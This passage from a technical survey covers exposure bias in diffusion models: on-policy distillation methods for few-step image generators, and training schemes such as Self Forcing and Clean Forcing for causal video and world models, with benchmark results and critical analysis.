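Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *pi-Flow*, give the student a different kind of output. At each of its few steps, the network produces a small formula, called a policy, that gives a velocity for any state and time until the next network call. The program can then take many tiny substeps almost for free. Training follows DAgger closely:

1. From a starting state, the student produces a policy.
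2. The program follows the policy to a random time within the step, in substeps of 1/128 of the whole run.
3. The teacher gives its velocity at the state reached there.
4. The student learns to reduce the squared difference between the policy's velocity and the teacher's.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found comparable performance whether the starting states came from noised real images or from the student's own runs. This counts against the view that a student needs real images in training to keep its outputs diverse. The four-step students distilled from two large text-to-image models, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, produced more varied pictures than the best DMD students. Training applied the teacher to states that the student's policy had reached, although with FLUX.1 the teacher helped to steer the training runs.

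The policy has to adjust when a state drifts off course. A simple version fixes its estimates of the clean image in advance for a set of times, regardless of the state the run reaches. A better version stores a mixture of Gaussian distributions and uses it to recompute the estimate for each new state. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with a single network call, the best FID was 4.44 for the simple version and 3.07 for the mixture version. With longer training, the mixture version reached 2.85, better than the 3.43 of MeanFlow, an earlier one-step method. With two calls it scored 1.97, worse than the 1.52 of another method, FACM.

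Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite DAgger's bound of O(nε), where n is the number of substeps, and call it strictly better than O(n²ε). The bound holds only if the teacher can recover from the student's states, and one of their own teachers, FLUX.1 dev, recovers poorly. It is itself a distilled model that imitates the effect of guidance in one pass, and it handles unfamiliar states less well than an ordinary guided model. They therefore let FLUX.1 dev control part of each training run, steadily reducing its share over time, which DAgger also allows.

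In October 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, showed that the student doesn't even need a policy. It keeps one constant velocity v for the whole step, and the teacher gives its velocity at random points along the resulting straight line:

loss = E‖v − v_teacher(x − τΔ·v, t − τΔ)‖, with τ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

Here x is the state at time t and Δ is the length of the step. Each update moves the student's velocity towards the teacher's along the line the student currently follows, which also changes that line.

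A small example shows why this works with four steps and less well with one. Suppose the data are single numbers with standard deviation 0.5 and the teacher's velocities are exact. With a squared error, the student settles where v equals the average of the teacher's velocities along its own line. The final standard deviation should be 0.5:

| Steps | Teacher with long Euler steps | Student at its optimum |
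|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.498 |

The student's remaining error comes from following a straight line within each step while the teacher's true path curves, so the two average velocities over different states. The more the path curves within a step, the more the teacher's velocity predictions along the line differ from one another.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues give this disagreement as a possible reason why training was unstable on video. A student of the image model Qwen-Image improved quickly, while a student of the 1.3-billion-parameter video model Wan2.1 produced pictures that got worse and then recovered between checkpoints. They add a small network that lets the path bend during training but forces it to end where the straight step ends. They discard this network after training, so generation needs no extra computation. They also push the student away from a weaker prediction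 by the same teacher. With both additions, a four-call student of FLUX.1 dev scored higher than its 50-call teacher on two tests of how well pictures follow their descriptions.

### Matching distributions along the student's run

Luo and colleagues combine trajectories with distribution matching. Their method, TDM, runs the student for K steps, saves every intermediate state, and moves the distribution of those states towards the teacher's distribution at the same noise level:

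loss = Σ_i KL(student's states at t_i ‖ teacher's states at t_i)

In practice, TDM adds more noise to each state before comparing. It uses a separate range of noise levels for each step, so one network can estimate the student's scores for all steps without mixing them up. DMD2 instead compares the student's estimate of the finished image at every step. TDM never has to run the teacher's sampler, and the student doesn't have to turn a given starting noise into the same image the teacher would.

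Luo and colleagues turned PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, into a four-step generator in only 500 iterations and two GPU hours, and people preferred its pictures to the teacher's. The larger model SDXL took two GPU days, compared with 160 for DMD2 on a similar type of GPU. With four network calls, the method raised the overall score of the video model CogVideoX-2B on a standard benchmark from 80.91 to 81.65. A student trained for K steps does worse with fewer, so a variant of the method trains the student for several values of K and gives it K as an input.

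DMD2 and TDM both train at the exact time steps that the student will use later. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation*, tested whether this is necessary. In each training iteration they drew a random number of steps at random times and ran the student along them. They also trained on states off the student's path. To get one, they start from a state x_t with predicted velocity v and move in a straight line to another random time t′:

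x_t′ = x_t + (t′ − t) · v

Because the true path is curved, the new state is off it in much the way that a long step would leave it. The table gives the results for four-step students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on HPSv3, a network's estimate of human preference:

| Variant | HPSv3 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 9.561 |
| Fixed time steps in training | 9.482 |
| Off-path states made by adding fresh noise | 9.516 |
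| No off-path states | 9.374 |
| DMD2 | 8.419 |
| Teacher with 100 network calls | 8.189 |

Random times work at least as well as the exact ones, although the gain of 0.08 is small, so the student doesn't need to train on its exact schedule. This doesn't undermine on-policy training, because the states still come from the student's predictions. The off-path states improved the score somewhat more.

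### Solvers fitted to a teacher's trajectories

An approach that takes less compute leaves the diffusion network unchanged and adjusts only the solver. In *Parallel Diffusion Solver via Residual Dirichlet Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fit between 6 and 45 parameters. These determine when the solver calls the network within each step and how it weights the outputs. They also slightly rescale the network's output and shift the step number, two corrections that Ning and Li and their colleagues had proposed to reduce exposure bias.

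During fitting, a teacher run and a student run start from the same noise, and the teacher has six extra time points inside each of the student's steps. The loss is the squared distance between the two runs at each noisy state. The student continues from its own states, so a mistake at an early step also affects the later losses. Fitting takes about three minutes for CIFAR-10 on one GPU. At three sequential network calls on bedroom photographs, the fitted solver reached an FID of 13.21, compared with 58.21 for the next best solver.

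Two details make these figures look better than they otherwise would. The solver makes two calls at once that are counted as one, which is fair for waiting time but not for total compute. For the finished image, the fitting loss measures distance in the features of an Inception network, which FID also uses, so the solver is trained partly on a measure related to its test score.

Wang, Li and colleagues note that fitting errors accumulate over very short runs and that viewers don't need images to match the teacher's exactly. They therefore add a second stage for text-to-image models that uses reinforcement learning to raise a preference score. Their solver scored 0.2482 with 20 model calls, slightly above the 0.2474 that the best ordinary solver scored with 50.

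One schedule may not suit every image. In *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the error of three-step runs against a 100-step run on artificial data. The average squared error was 0.0245 with the best shared schedule and 0.0122 with schedules fitted separately to each starting noise. The second figure is the lowest error such tailoring could reach, because fitting those schedules requires the 100-step result in advance. Their practical method instead trains a small network to predict a schedule from the starting noise.

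An earlier method, LD3, relaxes the target by letting the starting noise move slightly during fitting, so the student only has to reach the teacher's image from some noise close to the original.

### Students that copy their teacher's pairing

A deterministic teacher pairs each starting noise with one image. The DMD loss depends only on the distribution of images, not on this pairing. Li, Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a student that turns noise into points on a circle. Rotating the noise before the student maps it would change the point each noise vector maps to without changing the distribution or the loss.

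To measure how far a student keeps the pairing, they compare two average squared distances between teacher and student images:

pairing inefficiency = (distance when both start from the same noise) / (smallest distance under any pairing) − 1

An inefficiency near zero means that no other pairing of the teacher's and student's images would bring them much closer. For a two-dimensional chessboard pattern, the student reproduced the distribution but changed the pairing, and the inefficiency was 8.55. For handwritten digits it was 0.037, and the student's digits closely resembled those the teacher produced from the same noise. Training used neither an adversarial loss nor a loss on paired images, so the result didn't depend on them, and the teacher had not memorised its training images.

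The contrast between 8.55 and 0.037 comes partly from how the distance is measured. Li, Jones and colleagues estimate the smallest distance from 1,000 images per model. In two dimensions, 1,000 points lie close together, so there is nearly always a closer partner than the one from the same noise. Images have so many dimensions that 1,000 of them lie far apart, so the partner from the same noise can be the closest match even if it is only roughly similar.

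A comparison on the digits alone avoids most of this problem. The inefficiency fell from 1.05 with a teacher trained for 1,024 iterations to 0.39, 0.24 and 0.037 with teachers trained for 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. So students copy well-trained teachers more closely. Li, Jones and colleagues suggest that a finely structured distribution leaves the student little room to rearrange the pairing without producing bad images during training. The student also starts from the teacher's weights, which give it a rough version of the pairing. They call their evidence mainly correlational, and it covers only one-step students that generate small images.

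### Whether the student has to stay near the teacher's path

A student can produce good images without reproducing the teacher's pairing of noise with images. The chessboard student matched the distribution with a different pairing, and several few-step students scored higher than their teachers on preference tests, which a perfect imitation could not do. DMD students often end up near the teacher's pairing, although their loss doesn't require it.

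Useful guidance at the states the student actually reaches seems to be what matters. DDIL, π-Flow and TDM provide it in different ways, and all three improved on some methods without it. The teacher's path can still provide such guidance. A velocity or a pair of teacher steps takes little compute and gives the student a target for each state, which may be why π-Flow kept more variety than DMD students with the same number of calls.

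Preference scores are poor evidence on variety because they rate one picture at a time. A student that made the same attractive picture for every starting noise would score well. Anyone choosing a method should therefore generate many pictures per caption and measure coverage against real images. If the student has to reproduce the teacher's picture for a given noise, for example as a quick preview of the full model's output, it is safer to use a method that trains on the teacher's trajectories or velocities, and to measure the distance between the two pictures directly.

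## Video and world models that generate frame by frame

Most video diffusion models denoise all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can draw on both earlier and later ones. This keeps the clip coherent, but viewers can't watch the beginning until the whole clip is ready. A causal video model generates the video in order, one chunk of frames at a time. Live streaming, games and robot simulators need this because later frames have to respond to actions not yet taken. Generating in order adds a second source of exposure bias to the one inside the diffusion sampler.

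### A sampler inside a longer loop

A causal video model runs its diffusion sampler once per chunk:

1. Draw pure noise for the next chunk.
2. Denoise it in several steps. At each step, the network receives the noisy chunk, the text prompt and the history, which consists of the chunks it has already finished.
3. Add the finished chunk to the history.
4. If the history has outgrown the memory set aside for it, drop the oldest frames.
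5. Go back to step 1.

An error made while denoising a chunk may fade during the remaining denoising steps. But once the chunk is finished, the program never changes it, and any remaining defect is part of the input for every later chunk until the finished chunk drops out of the history.

Generating a long video takes many steps in sequence. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal version of Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model generates compressed frames, called latents, each of which represents four video frames. A chunk of three latents covers 0.75 seconds of video and takes 20 denoising steps, so a 50-second video needs about 67 chunks and more than 1,300 denoising steps. The model uses at most 21 latents (about 5 seconds) of history at any time.

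The history is kept short to save memory. The program caches intermediate results for every past frame so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Forcing*, put the cache for a one-minute video from a model of this size at 44.9 GB, 17 times the size of the model's weights.

### Where the training history comes from

The main training schemes differ in their history and in what the network has to match. The history gets closer to real use from top to bottom:

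| Scheme | History in training | What the network has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Real frames | The real next chunk |
| Diffusion Forcing | Real frames with random amounts of noise | The real next chunk |
| Self-resampling | Real frames that the model has noised and restored | The real next chunk |
| Self Forcing | Frames the model generated from pure noise | A teacher's distribution over whole clips |

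With teacher forcing, the program adds noise only to the current chunk and leaves the real frames before it clean. With x_i for the real chunk i, x_i^t for the same chunk with noise ε_i added, t_i for its noise level and y for the prompt, the loss is

L = Σ_i ‖f(x_i^t, x_{<i}, t_i, y) − (ε_i − x_i)‖²

This is the usual flow-matching loss with the real past as an extra input.

Diffusion Forcing, a 2024 method, draws a separate noise level for every frame, so the network learns to continue from noisy histories and becomes less sensitive to small defects in them. But the engineer still has to choose a noise level for the history at generation time. Clean histories are rare in training. If noise levels are spread evenly, five past frames all have less than 5% noise in only about 3 of 10 million examples. Noisy histories are more common in training but hide details that the next chunk needs. Zhao,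 Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relax Forcing* that random noise also looks nothing like the defects that build up during generation.

Self-resampling trains a model on histories that contain its own errors instead of random noise. Resampling Forcing, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds noise to real frames and has the current model restore them one after another. The model then learns to predict the real next chunk from these imperfect frames, and gradients do not pass back through the history.

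With a little noise, the restored frame is mostly the real one, so its errors are milder than those that occur in use. *OneFixer* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to the method for this reason. With a lot of noise, the errors are more realistic, but the restored frame may show something that never happened. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling then applies, because the real next chunk is the wrong target.

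### One iteration of Self Forcing

Self Forcing avoids this conflict because it sets no target for any single chunk. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for students that take four denoising steps per chunk. One training iteration works as follows:

1. Take a text prompt and draw a random number of denoising steps, from one to four.
2. Let the student generate the first chunk from pure noise in that many steps. Store the information needed for weight updates only for the last of them.
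3. Add the chunk to the history, block weight updates through it, and let the student generate the next chunk. Continue until the clip is 5 seconds long.
4. Add noise to the whole clip and update the student by distribution matching distillation, as for images. The teacher is an ordinary video model that processes all frames together.
5. Train the network that estimates the student's scores on the new clip.

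In training, as in use, the student generates all of the history. If its first chunk shows a dog, the rest of the clip only has to be a plausible continuation of that chunk.

On VBench, which combines visual quality and how well a video fits its prompt into one score, Self Forcing scores 84.31 with 4 denoising steps, and the ordinary Wan2.1 model of the same size scores 84.26 with 50. CausVid, an earlier causal model distilled from the same teacher, scores 81.20. Zheng and colleagues collected these scores from tests with different prompts and settings, so only CausVid's gap of about 3 points is large enough to be meaningful.

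Training clips are kept short partly because the GPU has to hold the intermediate results of one denoising step for every chunk until the update, so memory use grows with clip length even with the shortcuts in steps 2 and 3. The teacher was also trained on clips of about 5 seconds, and its scores are unreliable for longer ones. To generate a longer video, the student has to go beyond the length it was trained on. According to Zhao and colleagues, the program then starts a new window with only the last chunk of the old one and numbers the frames from zero again. Any defect in that chunk carries over into the new window.

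Later methods address these limits. Self-Forcing++ lets the student generate much longer videos in training and adds noise back to them so that the teacher can still guide the student. Context Forcing uses a teacher with a longer memory. Context-Matched Distillation uses a causal teacher, because an ordinary teacher's scores depend on later frames that the student doesn't have when it generates a chunk.

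Jeon and colleagues train a model to repair flawed computer renderings of real drives. The model starts each chunk from the rendering instead of pure noise and takes a single step, so it can generate its training history exactly as it will in use. The rendering largely fixes what the scene should look like, so real footage of the same scene remains the right target even when the history has drifted a little, and the method needs no teacher.

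The model was trained on sequences of 93 frames and tested on up to 900. It needed less than half the GPU hours to match the final quality of a Self Forcing pipeline built on the same network, and it kept improving with further training. On one of two datasets, though, the Self Forcing version had better pixel accuracy. In a driving simulation, a policy that received the repaired images collided a third less often than one that received the raw renderings.

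### Real history and generated history

Zheng and colleagues measured the outer loop's contribution using a causal model trained with teacher forcing. The model generated 1,000 clips of 5 seconds in two ways, once with real frames as history and once with its own. A scoring network rated each frame from 0 (bad) to 1 (excellent). With real history, quality was 0.824 in the first chunk and 0.822 in the twentieth. With the model's own history, it fell to 0.592 by the twentieth chunk, closer to "fair" than to "good".

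The sampler was the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the history. But the difference overstates the damage done by errors alone, because each chunk is only a quarter of a second long and the model with real history always has a real image from a moment earlier to copy detail from.

They also damaged the real history on purpose. Each past frame had a 30% chance of each of five defects, such as wrong brightness or a slight warp, so about five frames in six had at least one. Quality fell by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.138 when the model used its own history.

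Their explanation is that teacher forcing teaches the model to copy too much from the past, much as it did with Bengio and colleagues' speech network. Copying a texture from a perfect previous frame gives a lower loss than working it out from the noisy current chunk, but in use the model copies the defects too. Conditional residual prediction restricts this copying by running the same network twice:

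x̂_free = f(noisy chunk, prompt)

x̂_cond = f(noisy chunk, prompt, history)

prediction = x̂_free + x̂_cond

The first run has to predict the clean chunk as well as it can without any history, and the second only has to add what is missing. If a pixel's true value is 0.50 and the first run gives 0.46, the second has to add 0.04. The second run also receives the first run's internal results, but nothing passes back to the first run, so the second run's loss can't change the first prediction directly. The two runs share weights, so both losses train the same network.

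With unlimited data and capacity, the first run would learn the average clean chunk given the noisy one, the second would learn how the history changes that average, and their sum would be the same prediction that ordinary teacher forcing aims at. Any benefit must therefore come from how a network with limited data and capacity splits the prediction between the two runs.

The benefit is large. The table shows the results for models with 2 billion parameters that trained on the same 4 million clips. The last two columns are the average losses of quality from the two experiments above:

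| Model | VBench | Loss with own history | Loss with damaged history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 71.14 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
| Same, but predicting the clean chunk | 72.41 | | |
| With conditional residual prediction | 77.09 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Also with each frame compressed separately | 77.48 | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| All frames generated together | 77.28 | | |

The comparison with the last row slightly favors the causal models, because the model in that row predicts velocities, and switching from predicting velocities to predicting clean chunks raised the causal model's score by 1.27.

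The versions without the residual step had the lowest training loss on chunks with a history (0.0790 and 0.0792, against 0.0818 for the full method) but also the lowest VBench scores of all the variants (72.63 and 71.14). The loss only measures predictions from a perfect history, so a network that copies more from that history gets a lower loss.

Part of the drift comes from Wan2.1's compression program rather than the diffusion model, because the program uses earlier latents to decode each new one. Zheng and colleagues damaged only the first latent of real clips, and the damage was visible in every later frame they displayed. When they used the same program to compress each frame separately, damaging the first latent left all later frames unchanged. Separate compression explains the gain in the fourth row, but it no longer compresses four frames into one. The residual method also needs a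 second run of the network, and its tests cover only 5-second videos.

### Measuring the gap in velocity

Wang and colleagues tested longer videos and isolated the effect of the history at the level of a single network call. They take a noisy chunk z_t from a drifted video and compute the network's velocity twice, changing only the history:

Δ = v(z_t, clean history, t) − v(z_t, generated history, t)

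They then repeat the measurement with different random noise and calculate how much of Δ stays the same:

systematic share = ‖average Δ‖² / (‖average Δ‖² + variance of Δ)

The share was between 89% and 99% on three models, and about 95% overall. This supports the conclusion that the gap depends on the history and hardly at all on the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed correction can learn most of the gap, but a small correction would also need the gap to be similar from one video to the next, which the measurement doesn't show. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the trained correction closed about 85% of the gap on held-out clips in one test.

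The gap also includes differences that are not errors. The clean and generated histories begin with the same three latents and then diverge. If a person turns left in one and right in the other, the velocities differ even though neither video has a defect.

The correction, Clean Forcing, is a set of 5.9 million added weights, and the original model stays frozen. It trains in two stages:

1. Generate drifted videos with the original model. Train the added weights so that the network with the generated history gives the velocity that the frozen network gives with the clean one.
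2. Generate new videos with the correction active, add them to the earlier ones as DAgger does, and continue training. An extra loss penalizes the gap that each corrected chunk causes in the following chunk.

The clean histories can come from the same model, which doesn't drift when it generates 5 seconds of video all at once instead of in chunks. So no real video is necessary, and 300 of these clips are enough. The procedure takes about a day on one GPU.

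The table shows image quality for 128 prompts, as estimated by MUSIQ, a network that scores single images up to 100. The last column compares the content of the last fifth of the video with that of the first fifth, where 1 would mean the same:

| Model | First 10 seconds | All 50 seconds | Similarity to opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Wan2.1 | 56.1 | 44.8 | 0.34 |
| Same, with noise on the history | 61.2 | 49.1 | |
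| Clean Forcing, no real video | 68.6 | 66.9 | 0.68 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | 66.8 | 67.0 | 0.80 |
| Self Forcing | 70.4 | 69.3 | 0.49 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 0.70 |

The uncorrected model's quality drops mostly at the start, averaging 56 over the first 10 seconds, about 43 over the next 20 and 41 over the last 20. Little quality is left to lose after the early drop, so the decline doesn't accelerate as it would in the quadratic worst case for compounding errors that Wang and colleagues cite.

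They also report that noise on the history fails to reduce drift, because the difference in quality between the first 10 seconds and the whole video grew slightly, from 11.3 to 12.1. The difference did grow, but by about as much as the uncertainty, and quality improved by 4 to 5 points both at the start and overall. Noise seems to help only a model that has trained with it. This model had learned to continue from noisy histories through Diffusion Forcing. On a model trained with teacher forcing, the same noise lowered quality from 51.5 to 47.8, although that test had only 16 prompts. SkyReels-V2, which drifts little, uses noisy histories both in training and when generating video.

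Self Forcing has the best scores in the table, and the content of its videos changes more. Yet 33 people who compared the last 10 seconds of each video preferred Clean Forcing with 40 real clips to Self Forcing in 84% of judgments. MUSIQ rates frames one at a time, so it can miss the slow colour shift in Self Forcing's videos. The same people were split on whether Self Forcing or Clean Forcing was more stable, and they found SkyReels-V2 more stable than Clean Forcing in 79% of judgments.

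Adding the correction to Self Forcing's own model lowered quality from 69.3 to 47.5. The velocity gap in that model was already about ten times smaller, and only 65% to 80% of it was systematic, so the correction introduced more error than it removed. This suggests that training on the student's own videos had already removed most of the effect of the history.

### Games and robots

A world model predicts what happens next given the actions of a player or a robot. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a game in which players drive cars to hit a ball into a goal. The model generates the views of four players at 20 frames per second on one GPU, and its stable runs are the longest among recent examples. Although it trained on short clips, its frames as a set resembled real gameplay equally well out to five minutes,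 the longest run the researchers measured. They also saw runs of several hours without collapse. They attribute this stability to Diffusion Forcing and distillation to a few steps.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that teacher forcing usually works better than Diffusion Forcing for text-to-video models. Drift is probably easier to avoid in a game. A game has few kinds of scene, and 10,000 hours of training data cover most of what can happen in them, so even a flawed state is likely to resemble something the model has seen. The players' actions also keep giving the model correct information that it did not generate.

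Clean Forcing also reduced drift in world models, though they had little to begin with. It cut the difference between the opening and the whole video by 48% from 1.70 on HY-WorldPlay, where the user controls the camera, and by 60% from 2.44 on the driving model OmniDreams. The OmniDreams videos also had 17% less motion.

A simulator has to predict the results of actions as well as make good images. Hu and colleagues noticed that their models made plausible frames early in training and spent most of the remaining time learning which action leads to which result. Robot navigation tests this directly, because a planner uses the model to compare possible routes. *AR Forcing* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) continues training such a model on histories of its own predictions, with the real next frames as targets. Real targets are reasonable here because the recorded actions determine most of what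 the camera sees next.

The history the model sees in training still differs slightly from the one it sees in use. Each training prediction starts from the real next frame with noise added and takes a single step, so the real frame leaks into the history, as it does in self-resampling. Longer runs in training still helped. On RECON, a set of outdoor drives, FID after 16 seconds was 78.0 when the model predicted 4 frames in a row during training, 69.5 with 8 and 66.0 with 16, against 77.3 for NWM, the same model trained with real histories. On the indoor dataset HuRoN, the new model was better than NWM at first but worse after 16 seconds, with an FID of 99.6 against 84.2.

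The next table gives the error of the planned route after 16 seconds. Lower is better:

| Dataset | Real history (NWM) | Own predictions (AR Forcing) | Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 27.27 | 27.27 | 36.64 |
| HuRoN | 58.26 | 56.70 | 62.65 |
| SCAND | 24.61 | 18.38 | 30.13 |

On RECON, AR Forcing had a clear advantage at 4 seconds (1.69 against 3.25) and 8 seconds (5.80 against 8.83), but no advantage at 16 seconds. It trained 7.67 times slower per sample, so the ordinary model could have trained on many more samples in the same computing time.

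Self Forcing did worse than the model trained only on real histories. Yang and colleagues suggest that Self Forcing's loss rewards realistic video more than correct responses to actions. If the robot turns left and the video shows a convincing corridor to the right, a loss on the distribution of videos may not penalize the error much, but a loss on the real next frame does.

### Lower prediction error and better plans

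You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, argue that training on a model's own rollouts doesn't improve planning even when it lowers the prediction error. They study models that predict a compact description of the scene, without generating images. A planner simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost, for instance the smallest distance from the goal. Let D̂(u) be the predicted cost of a plan u and D(u) its true cost. If û is the plan it chooses and u* the best plan available, then

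D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 · max over all plans u of |D̂(u) − D(u)|

To see why, let g be the maximum. The true cost of û exceeds its predicted cost by at most g, the predicted cost of û is no higher than that of u*, and the predicted cost of u* exceeds its true cost by at most g.

A single badly misjudged plan can matter more than the average error. Suppose a model learned from recordings in which a robot always goes from one room to the other through the door. Because the robot never drives into the wall in the recordings, the model may predict that it would pass straight through. The planner will then choose that route, which looks shortest. You et al. call such a plan a hole. Rollout training improves predictions along the recorded routes, so it may leave the hole unchanged.

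The proof shows that lower error on familiar states can't guarantee better plans. The paper's further claim, that rollout training leaves success unchanged, doesn't follow. Training a model on its own predictions also exposes it to states slightly outside the recordings, and a planner may reach some of them.

Their own test gave mixed results. They trained models either on one step at a time or on rollouts, using the same six-step stretches of data and three random seeds for each method. In a navigation task with two rooms, the planner succeeded in 88.0% of attempts with one-step training and 88.7% with rollout training, which is no real difference. In a task where a robot pushes an object, the rates were 84.7% and 91.3%. Much of that gain comes from a single weak seed in the one-step runs, at 78%, and without it the one-step rate would be 88%.

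The evidence against using the ordinary loss to choose a model is stronger. You and colleagues found that, across all their runs, prediction error on recorded data had almost no correlation with success (0.02), while accuracy on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62. But choosing models by this accuracy did no better in their tests than choosing them by success rate. It therefore makes sense to judge a robot's world model by the plans it produces. To fill the holes, they recommend adding recordings of unusual actions or penalizing plans that lead far from the data.

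### Forgetting and standing still

A model without exposure bias would still lose anything that drops out of its input. If the model has a 5-second history and the camera turns away from a house for 10 seconds, the house is no longer in the input when the camera turns back, so even a perfect model would have to invent a new one.

Keeping the whole history doesn't solve this, since it also keeps the damaged frames. When Wang and colleagues stopped deleting old frames from a model trained with teacher forcing, the drop in quality from the opening to the full 50-second video rose from 11.1 to 16.3 points. Keeping only the first chunk along with the recent ones reduced it to 8.5, and reserving half the window for the opening reduced it to 5.3. The first frames make a good anchor because they have the fewest errors.

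However, anchors tend to limit motion. Zhao and colleagues generated one-minute videos with Self Forcing and varied which frames it kept. With only the opening frames, the subject kept its appearance but hardly moved. With only the most recent frames, the video was smooth from moment to moment but unstable over time. Frames from the middle encouraged movement but let the subject's identity change. Their method keeps some frames from each group, choosing middle frames that resemble the opening ones but differ from the latest. It needs no training. Compared with plain Self Forcing, it raised the score for the amount of motion by 67% and the overall score by 5.7%.

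Xu and colleagues instead train the model to keep a small set of image regions it uses repeatedly. Compared with Self Forcing, this raised VBench scores by 0.26 at 5 seconds, 0.68 at 20 seconds and 2.74 at one minute, and cut peak cache memory by 42%. The growing advantage fits the idea that forgetting matters more the longer a video runs, although forgetting less may also reduce drift.

Clean Forcing also tends to stay near the opening, and the version with the least drift had the highest similarity to its first frames, 0.80. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 5-second reference clips, in which little changes, are partly responsible. When they tried a teacher that also had access to real future frames, the scenes progressed more but became blurry, presumably because the student can't predict which future to move towards.

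Videos with almost no motion can also score well on quality measures. In one comparison, history guidance scored 94.5 for smooth motion, above the uncorrected model's 91.1, but only 0.8 for the amount of motion, against the uncorrected model's 29.7. Evaluations of long videos therefore need a separate measure of how much happens in them, and tests of memory need a camera that turns away from a scene and then returns to it.
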